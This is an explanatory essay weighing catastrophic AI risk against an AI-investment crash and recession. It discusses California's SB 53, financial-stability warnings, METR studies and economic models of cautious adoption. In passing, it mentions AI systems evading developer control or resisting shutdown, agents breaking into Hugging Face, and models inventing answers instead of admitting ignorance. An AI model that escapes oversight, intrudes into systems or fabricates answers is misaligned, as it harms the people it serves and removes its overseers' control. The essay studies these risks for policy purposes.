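# Catastrophic AI risk and the risk of an AI-driven recession: how they differ and how to weigh them

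## What separates a catastrophe from an economic crash

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm in two different ways. AI systems might kill people or destroy property on a large scale, because someone misuses them or because their makers lose control of them. Or the investment boom that funds AI might collapse and push the wider economy into a recession, even if no AI system malfunctions. People who worry about AI disagree over which danger should come first. They disagree partly about facts and values, but a fair amount of the disagreement arises because writers on both sides use "catastrophe" to mean whichever danger they fear.

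### The terms

A recession is a broad fall in output, income and employment that lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body, decides when one began and ended. It considers how deep, widespread and long the fall was, and according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only from February to April, but activity fell so far, across so much of the economy, that the committee counted it anyway. The committee relies mainly on monthly figures for income, jobs, consumer spending, sales and industrial production. Share prices are not among them, so the stock market can fall a long way without a recession.

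A bubble exists when asset prices are well above what the assets' future earnings can justify. The British railway bubble of the 1840s is a standard example. Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at Fortune, groups it with the canal mania of the 1830s and the dot-com crash of 2000 as episodes that began with a real breakthrough, drew in more capital than the returns could support, and ended in a recession. The railways remained just as useful even though some of their investors were ruined.

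Here, an AI crash means a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets together with a pullback in AI investment. None had happened by early December 2026, so this example is hypothetical. Matthew Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, points out that many AI data centres are financed by loans that fall due within a few years. Suppose the revenue has not arrived by then, so lenders refuse to renew the loans, builders cancel their chip orders, and investors sell shares in the eight technology companies that, by Scherer's count, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. The result would be an AI crash, but it would become a recession only if the losses spread to household spending, jobs and lending.

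Catastrophic risk is the chance of large-scale death or destruction from AI. One example is a model that gives a small group expert help in releasing a biological weapon. Existential risk is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is a system far more capable than any human that escapes control and cannot be shut down, after which people either die out or lose any say over their future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of this outcome, titled his latest book on it *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

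### A line in California law

California's legislature has already had to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

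The statute, which readers can find in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, defines a catastrophic risk by size and by cause. On size, a frontier model must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. On cause, the model must be doing one of the following:

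- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under a separate clause, "the loss of value of equity does not count" towards the property total, so falling share prices do not add to it. A California State Assembly committee analysis has the same wording.

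Legislators added the clause late. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in another California State Assembly analysis, set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". A share is arguably such a right, so a big enough fall in a share price might have qualified. A later floor analysis from the California Legislature lists lost equity value among the exemptions added by amendment. Legislators had some reason to state this exemption explicitly, because the final law defines property to include intangible property, and shares are intangible.

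An ordinary market crash wouldn't meet California's definition of a catastrophe even without the exclusion for equity losses, because no model would have done any of the listed things. The exclusion matters when a model causes both property damage and a fall in share prices. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $200 million worth of other companies' servers without hurting anyone, the developer's shares might lose $50 billion the next morning. Only the $200 million would count under SB 53, so the incident would not qualify as a catastrophe.

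Other classifiers draw the boundary elsewhere. The OECD's *Potential AI Market Bubble Poses Economic Risk in 2026* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classifies a possible AI bubble as an "AI hazard" because it could plausibly cause economic harm, even though, by its own account, no AI system has malfunctioned or been misused. This approach puts almost any harm with AI somewhere in its history on one list, which is useful for collecting news stories but much less useful for deciding how to respond to the harms.

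### Scale, probability, recoverability and horizon

Scale separates the two risks clearly only at the top end, where no recession comes close to human extinction. California's threshold for catastrophe is low enough that fifty-one serious injuries or $1.1 billion in ruined equipment would meet it. Scherer puts Big Tech's expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $650 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. If the companies cut that by a tenth, the $65 billion in lost orders would be 65 times the law's property threshold, but nobody would call it a catastrophe. A mild recession can easily cost more money than a small catastrophe. Whether it does more harm overall depends on how one weighs lives against dollars.

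The two risks differ more sharply in probability, and the evidence behind the estimates differs as much as the estimates themselves. Economists have a long record of past recessions, from which anyone can work out a rough base rate and then argue about whether the AI boom makes the next one more likely. There is no such record for AI takeovers, so estimates rest on arguments about how capable systems behave, laboratory tests and expert judgement, and people who have read the same material reach very different figures.

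Another difference is recoverability, meaning how far and how fast a society can return to its earlier path. The NBER notes that most recessions are brief, but that the economy may take much longer to regain its old peak or trend. A recession can also do lasting harm to individuals even if the economy recovers. A worker who loses a job at 55, for example, may not work again. Still, economies do recover, whereas extinction is by definition permanent. Most of the events California's legislators had in mind fall between these extremes. An attack that kills several hundred people, for example, is irreversible for the victims, but society can survive it. Recoverability therefore separates existential risk from everything else more clearly than it separates catastrophes from crashes, and arguments based on irreversibility apply fully only to existential risk.

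The last criterion is time horizon. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* gives a rough picture of how experts rank risks over different periods. The Forum asked respondents to score the severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and ranked the risks by average score.

| Risk | Rank over two years (to 2028) | Rank over ten years (to 2036) |
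|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Economic downturn | 11 | 24 |
| Asset bubble burst | 18 | 27 |

AI harms climbed further between the two lists than any other risk, while both economic risks sank. No economic risk has made the ten-year top ten in the last five years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). One plausible reason is that respondents expect economies to have recovered by then, in which case the ten-year ranking partly reflects how recoverable they think each harm is.

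The table supports only limited conclusions. The survey's appendix, also from the World Economic Forum, shows that 1,105 people scored severity, not likelihood. They answered in August and September 2025, before a year of rapid change in AI and its financing. The categories are also broad. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers any negative consequence for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so people who fear mass unemployment and people who fear extinction would both score it highly. "Asset bubble burst" includes housing and cryptocurrencies. "Economic downturn" means a global contraction or several years of near-zero or slow global growth, which is more severe than many national recessions.

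Some people see AI harm as a near-term threat. In a separate poll, the Forum asked over 11,000 people across 116 economies to name the biggest threats to their own country in the next two years. Respondents in the United States ranked an economic downturn first and AI harms fourth, while those in Germany ranked AI harms first and a downturn second. Saudi respondents ranked a bursting asset bubble first, with AI harms just behind.

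### When AI disappoints and when it works

The two disasters also depend on different things being true of the technology. Scherer's crash comes from people overestimating AI, while a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes needs systems capable enough to help build a weapon or escape their developer's control. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that evidence for one is evidence against the other.

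A boom can go bust without the technology failing. The technology only has to earn less, or later, than investors have paid for. Scherer, who doubts that an AI revolution is coming, says the risk of a crash is high even if AI proves transformative in the long run, because the loans will have to be repaid sooner. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, points out in ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount* that the internet ended up exceeding expectations and still produced the dot-com bubble. In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht warns colleagues in frontier AI policy against dismissing talk of a bubble, because there can be one "on top of a very real phenomenon".

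ChannelNews also reports a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, that AI could hurt the economy whether it disappoints or succeeds. If it disappoints, today's investments may never earn the profits that would justify them. If it delivers large gains in efficiency, it could replace workers, who would then spend less. In that second case, AI could cause a recession without an AI crash, and the AI companies might be doing very well.

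A crash can happen if AI is weak, if strong AI arrives late, or if strong AI arrives on time but investors had priced in more. A catastrophe requires AI that is strong in at least one dangerous respect. A person can consistently expect both within the same few years.

### Who watches which risk

Central banks and financial regulators monitor the risk of a crash. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, warned in June 2026 that the AI buildout resembles earlier capital booms that ended badly. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) adds that the world economy is unusually dependent on this one boom to keep growing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, judges that current valuations rest on very ambitious earnings expectations. It also raises concern that circular financing, in which AI companies and their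 suppliers fund one another's purchases, makes real demand hard to gauge. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from the same month, says the financing has grown so complex and opaque that trouble in one market is increasingly likely to spread to others.

The institutions that handle catastrophic risk are newer and less developed. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test advanced models, and the leading companies have their own safety teams. California's SB 53 relies heavily on the companies. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that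 office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million per violation. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and outside testing, but does not include the developer's debts.

The division of labour between those who watch for economic crashes and those who watch for catastrophes has begun to blur, mostly because financial authorities are taking up AI safety. In September 2026 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI "kill switch", as Popowicz reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). He also urged rigorous testing of frontier models while the Bank was flagging $450 billion of AI-related debt, according to Ingham in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly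 significant* (2026). In November he told an audience in Zurich that investors may be pricing in gains that come late or never, and that frontier AI has raised the risk of cyberattacks, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). The Bank's November report cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to control AI agents and to align them (make them pursue the aims people intend). The Bank is concerned with the safety of the financial system, a far narrower concern than extinction. But California's list also includes a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, so both groups are watching for that event.

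### Three positions

Scherer and others who are more concerned about a crash argue that the AI bubble is the real and near danger, and that talk of apocalypse distracts policymakers from it. Those more concerned about catastrophic risk reply that economies recover from recessions, whereas the worst AI outcomes would be permanent. A third group thinks the economic danger is slowing AI down, because restrictions would block the investment and growth it can bring.

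## The case that a market crash is the more urgent threat

Scherer works at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against corporate monopolies. He thinks AI could cost millions of Americans their jobs, but through a financial crash rather than automation. He also thinks the politicians best placed to warn of this are preoccupied with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far smarter than any human. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of big business. In autumn 2025 Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. The figure came from ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to identify the most vulnerable occupations. In February 2026 Sanders told the Senate that some knowledgeable people see superintelligence as a threat to the human race, and soon afterwards he met Yudkowsky. Scherer takes this as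 a sign that even critics of the AI industry now accept its forecasts about AI.

Two Open Markets Institute reports set out the financial half of the argument more fully. Scherer wrote the first, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, in the spring of 2026. *Brace for Impact*, published in October with Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter rules on finance, covers the weaknesses in the financial system that could turn an AI crash into a full financial crisis. Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* (2026) uses the phrase "primed to pop" in its headline. Wilkins (2026), in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*, quotes the institute's judgement that the odds of a "deep and severe AI crash are rapidly increasing". He also quotes its comparison with 2008: financiers are repackaging speculative data-centre debt and selling it to pension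 funds and university endowments, much as banks once did with risky mortgages.

These works make three separate arguments. The first is that AI is too unreliable to cause either mass unemployment or a catastrophe. This is the only one of the three that is relevant to how likely a catastrophe is. The second is that a crash can happen even if AI transforms the economy, because the loans fall due before the revenue arrives. The third is that talk of superintelligence distracts policymakers and helps the industry.

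### Is AI too unreliable to be dangerous?

Large language models predict text one small chunk at a time, and Scherer argues that they have no grasp of whether the result is true. He borrows the label "bullshit machines" from Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington, who use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that shows no regard for the truth. On this view, engineers can never remove the errors, and AI agents, which are language models with access to other software or to one another, often repeat and amplify them. Companies need fewer workers only when each worker can do more, and Scherer sees no sign of that. He therefore treats fears of mass job loss, like fears of extinction, as speculation.

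Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, has decent evidence about the economy as a whole. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany, about 80% of which reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. He expects productivity gains to keep disappointing because people have to supervise the tools and correct their mistakes. As late as November 2026, the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

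Scherer's best-known evidence is now dated. He cites a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19% less productive, though the programmers believed the tools had made them more productive by about the same amount. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the study between February and June 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were good models at the time but are now long out of date.

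METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

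Both newer intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't prove that AI sped anyone up. But METR has good reason to think the figures understate the effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. METR now thinks AI probably does speed developers up, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much.

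METR did find a slowdown with early-2025 tools, but it no longer treats that result as a guide to current tools. Scherer could have known this, because his essay mentions a video that Sanders released in March 2026, after the update came out.

Later evidence points further in the same direction, at least inside the leading laboratories. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. This is compatible with Storm's figure of 80% of firms noticing nothing, because an AI company is about the most favourable workplace for AI.

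The claim that errors are built in also needs qualifying. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of admitting they don't know, on questions they can't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A trait that varies this much between models can hardly be a fixed consequence of predicting text, though Scherer is right that some of the best models still make things up constantly.

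An unreliable model can also produce reliable results if something else checks its work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). If a proof passes the checker, it doesn't matter how reliable the model that wrote it is.

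AI can be too unreliable for many business uses and still be dangerous. A company that uses AI to process invoices needs nearly all of them to be right. Someone using AI to break into a computer network needs only one attempt in a thousand to work, and will know at once when it does. Agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Unreliability gives more protection when errors take longer to detect. For example, a person following a model's faulty instructions for making a pathogen might waste months before discovering the mistake.

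A system's unreliability can also cause harm if people trust the system anyway. In his report for the Open Markets Institute, Scherer writes that the American military's Maven targeting system, which used Anthropic's Claude, may have played a role in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school that killed 168 people. Whether it did is still unsettled. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Scherer uses this example to argue that AI is too error-prone to be worth bailing out. If he is right about what happened, it also shows that error-prone AI can help to kill far more than 50 people, the number in California's definition of a catastrophe.

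The argument from unreliability therefore gives some reason to doubt forecasts of imminent mass unemployment, but very little reason to dismiss catastrophic risk. Scherer's other arguments support taking a crash seriously, but they don't justify ignoring a possible catastrophe.

### Loans that fall due before the revenue arrives

People who think well of AI can also accept the financial argument. Ryan Cummings, chief of staff at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses AI to code. In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025), he says that the revenue and productivity gains are real but fall well short of what the market has priced in. He adds that revolutionary technologies such as railways and factory electrification took a long time to spread, partly because companies needed time to learn how to use them.

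A delay in AI profits can cost investors a lot of money even if the technology eventually does everything its makers promised. Suppose investors expect a stream of profits from AI, then learn that the same profits will arrive five years later. If they discount future money at 10% a year, the stream is now worth 1/1.1^5, or about 62%, of what they thought, a loss of about 38%. Big technology companies also earn money from other things, so their shares would fall by less. Still, Cummings thinks a lasting fall of 20% to 40% in the stock market would probably cause a recession through the wealth effect, as households that had lost savings cut their spending.

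Debt makes the timing more dangerous because borrowers have to repay on a fixed date, while shareholders can wait for profits. According to the Open Markets Institute, AI infrastructure projects took on $125 billion of new debt in the first ten months of 2025, more than seven times as much as in the same months of 2024. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, may supply another $800 billion for data centres over three years. If a data centre has a four-year loan but its customers don't arrive until year seven, its owner must find a new lender in year four or default, even if the data centre would eventually have been busy.

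The hardware may not last until year seven either. Railway track and fibre-optic cable last for decades, but AI chips last less than ten years, and far less at full capacity. Scherer says the largest companies replace theirs every two to three years, though several of them spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. An owner who waits out a long delay may have to buy the equipment twice.

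A crash is still not certain, because lenders who believe in AI can refinance the loans, and the largest companies have plenty of other income. Cummings also thinks people make too much of where the money came from. The financing affects who goes bankrupt and how quickly, but if a company spends $400 billion and gets $50 billion back, its shareholders have lost $350 billion whether it borrowed the money or took it out of profits.

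The argument about loans still holds if AI turns out to be as powerful as its makers say, but it is weaker. More capable models attract more customers, and the revenue figures in Scherer's spring report are already out of date. He put the AI revenue of the five largest data-centre companies at an estimated $25 billion for 2025, about 4% of what they planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). But powerful AI could still earn disappointing profits for those who funded it. Scherer notes that many Chinese models are free to build on, and if competition forces prices down, most of the benefit will go to AI's users.

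Scherer and his colleagues are less clear about how far a crash would spread. In the spring he argued that AI companies "do not present a real risk of contagion" because they hold no deposits, so an ordinary bankruptcy court can deal with them. By October his institute was warning, in words that Wilkins quotes, that a crash "could spread well beyond the tech sector". Both claims can be true, because an AI company can go through bankruptcy in an orderly way while its lenders pass their losses on to others. The spring report also acknowledges that private lenders are heavily exposed and that banks have close ties to those lenders. But Scherer and his colleagues do seem to emphasize a low risk of contagion when arguing against a bailout and a high one when arguing for new regulation.

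The comparison with 2008 is also open to dispute. *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, an article Scherer co-wrote for the Boston Globe, claims that a burst bubble could do more economic harm than the 2008 financial crisis. A Bank for International Settlements official whom Lichtenberg quotes thinks a correction could unwind faster than past banking crises. Cummings expects something milder. In 2008 most Americans had their wealth in their homes, and every large bank held assets that depended on mortgages, so lending froze just as households became poorer. Households and banks do not yet depend on AI shares and loans to the same extent.

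In an interview with Washington Monthly (2026), Asad Ramzanali, who wrote *After the AI Crash* (2026) for Vanderbilt University, calls the outcome a "bubble" if the damage stays mostly within the AI sector and a "crash" if it spreads through the economy. He also gives what may be the best reason for urgency, which is that after an economy-wide crash Congress will be in a hurry and will set aside any broad reform that takes time to work out. Anyone who wants better rules therefore has to write them before the crash, even if it is some years off.

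### Does talk of superintelligence distract anyone?

Critics were calling talk of AI doomsday a distraction well before the current boom. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics then had in mind present harms such as biased algorithms. Scherer instead names a market crash as the present risk, and adds that accepting the premise that transformation is imminent lets the industry set the terms of debate.

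That addition relies on the argument from unreliability. He writes, "Such deference would make sense if the premise had merit", but rejects the premise because he thinks AI is weak. If AI is becoming very capable, planning for that is sensible policy, regardless of who profits.

He has better support for the claim that grand predictions inflate bubbles. The journalist Brian Merchant told Hendrix that Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 technology booms and found that a shared story about the future was one of four features that help produce a bubble. Executives who promise superintelligence within a few thousand days are plainly telling such a story. It is much less clear whether people who warn of extinction also raise share prices. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests a simpler explanation for why hype and alarm rose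 together, which is that ChatGPT's success caused both. Even if the alarm brought in some investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone had stopped working on present harms.

Some of Scherer's own examples suggest that warnings about powerful AI can hurt the industry. In February 2026 a small firm called Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents displace millions of white-collar workers in 2028, and stock markets fell sharply. Yudkowsky supports a moratorium on building data centres, which would hurt the industry far more than most financial regulation. Warnings about a crash can also serve the industry. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and that the country must not go backwards. Scherer reads this as an early move towards a bailout. If a claim's usefulness to AI companies were a reason to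 distrust it, that would apply to his own warning of a recession too.

Researchers have directly tested only the part of the argument about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were.

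Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, contrary to the critics' view that attention to one reduces concern about the other. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

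The experiments have limits that matter for Scherer's version of the argument. Reading headlines in a survey is very different from years of exposure to books, speeches and films. The immediate harms in the experiments were social problems such as bias in AI systems, so the results do not show whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about a market crash. Survey respondents can also be very worried about every risk at once, while a legislature has to divide limited hearing time and staff among them.

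Later work has not overturned the finding. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They say that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, stories about extinction are not a very effective distraction, though Scherer could fairly reply that campaigners should talk about jobs and pensions instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still describes the wider question as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,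 who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view.

Legislators and officials are paying attention to the bubble. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent received on 22 January 2026 about AI companies' growing use of complex and opaque debt. In June, West (2026) told the same committee that AI had concentrated risk in the economy, whether or not the bubble bursts. By July, the Treasury had a draft report on what might happen if AI repeats the dot-com bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026). Central banks have also issued warnings. These steps fall well short of new rules, and the Open Markets Institute says federal regulators are loosening the existing ones. But officials can fail to act on a danger they know about for many reasons, including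 lobbying and a belief that markets will correct themselves.

Showing that superintelligence is the reason would require comparing how much time committees and their staff spent on financial oversight before and after the subject became prominent in Washington. Scherer offers no such comparison. The committees that oversee banks are also mostly not the ones that write AI safety law, so time spent on one subject does not always reduce the time available for the other.

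## The case that catastrophic risk should come first

People who put catastrophe first can accept nearly everything Scherer writes about the financing of AI, and may even agree that a crash is nearer and more likely than a catastrophe. They argue that a crash would be the smaller loss, largely because societies recover from crashes, and that a government should guard first against harm it can't undo.

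### Losses that nobody can undo

After a crash, a society can work out what went wrong and change its rules. Congress created federal deposit insurance after the bank runs of the early 1930s, and runs by ordinary American savers have been rare since. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord doesn't count a disaster as existential if humanity ever recovers from it, even if recovery takes many thousands of years.

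The test for an existential catastrophe is very strict. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* reports that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 0.1%. He evidently expects humanity to recover from nearly all such wars, including ones that kill billions.

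People often argue that economies recover but the dead do not return. This is a reason to weigh any death more heavily than lost income, but the argument is strongest for disasters that pass Ord's test.

Some economists think AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would outgrow people's by more every year. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, add that climate change allows some trial and error, whereas humanity may get only one attempt at controlling a superhuman AI. Both arguments concern a system that people cannot switch off. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to work on preventing loss of control, or attacks with weapons that could kill nearly everyone, than to work on AI misuse in general.

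### Moving slowly while learning

Irreversible harm can also justify delay, even when nobody knows whether the harm will happen. Acemoglu and Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have dangerous uses that eventually lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to drop chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

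Waiting is useful because every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's worked example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous in this way, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. By the paper's formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is:

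Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is how much more the new technology, N, produces than the old one, O. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is a stuck sector's total loss over all future years, which consists of the output it could have had from the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates.

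Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so the damage grows as fast as the technology. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent stream of damage growing at 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows at 3.8%, the figure is 500 times. A few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of the benefit, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. In their results, full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. By the paper's formula, the safest sectors should switch sooner in the faster case, after about nine years instead of eighteen, while the dangerous uses should wait longer.

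Unregulated companies would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. The paper's remedies are sector-specific taxes on use, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The 60-year result depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate, and if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason for faster adoption. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Using 1% instead of 20% cuts the wait for full adoption to about 9 years in the slower-growth case and 15 in the faster one, and using one in a million cuts it to about a day. These figures assume damage of at most five times a sector's output, which is a poor description of extinction, and according to the paper, its measure of damage may not suit existential risk.

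Two other assumptions favour delay. In the model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying it out in a few sectors. The technology in the model also keeps improving however few customers it has. Real AI developers need revenue, or at least investors who expect some, and decades of slow adoption would ruin many of them, so following the model's timetable for AI would probably involve an AI crash. Gans (2024) cites evidence that legal uncertainty alone can deter innovation, since patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

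### Counting people who are not yet born

Ord and Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, also count the loss of future generations. The best-known version of the argument has three premises: the number of future people could be enormous, their lives would probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent ten trillion lives, more than a thousand for every person alive today. Ord also argues that each generation inherits the work of thousands of earlier ones and should not be the one that fails to pass it on.

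Many people deny that it is a loss if someone is never born. Views on extinction also depend on how researchers ask about it. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

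Shulman and Thornley worry instead that the argument "overshoots". If ten trillion lives are at stake, even a tiny cut in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that took this seriously might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and it would soon lose the support of most of its citizens. Ord disagrees, because someone can value future people equally and still think there are limits to what a state may demand of people now. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government can't use such limits to work out how much risk reduction it should expect for each billion dollars. That seems right, and it gives a finance ministry good reason to look for another argument, though it doesn't show that future people count for nothing.

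### A calculation that counts only the living

Shulman and Thornley offer one that leaves future generations out. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Richard Posner, then a federal judge, had done for similar disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they propose a package of American measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The calculation has four steps:

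1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
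4. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is well above the cost, and about $517 billion of it goes to Americans alive today. Using numbers that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points and a value of $11.8 million per life, the package is worth more than 20 times its cost.

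They also argue that ignoring future generations makes surprisingly little difference to existential risk. Many of the best measures for protecting the distant future also save people now, and each extra measure achieves less than the one before. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two things go wrong, each with a 10% chance, so the total risk is 1%. Halving one of those chances removes half a percentage point of risk, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

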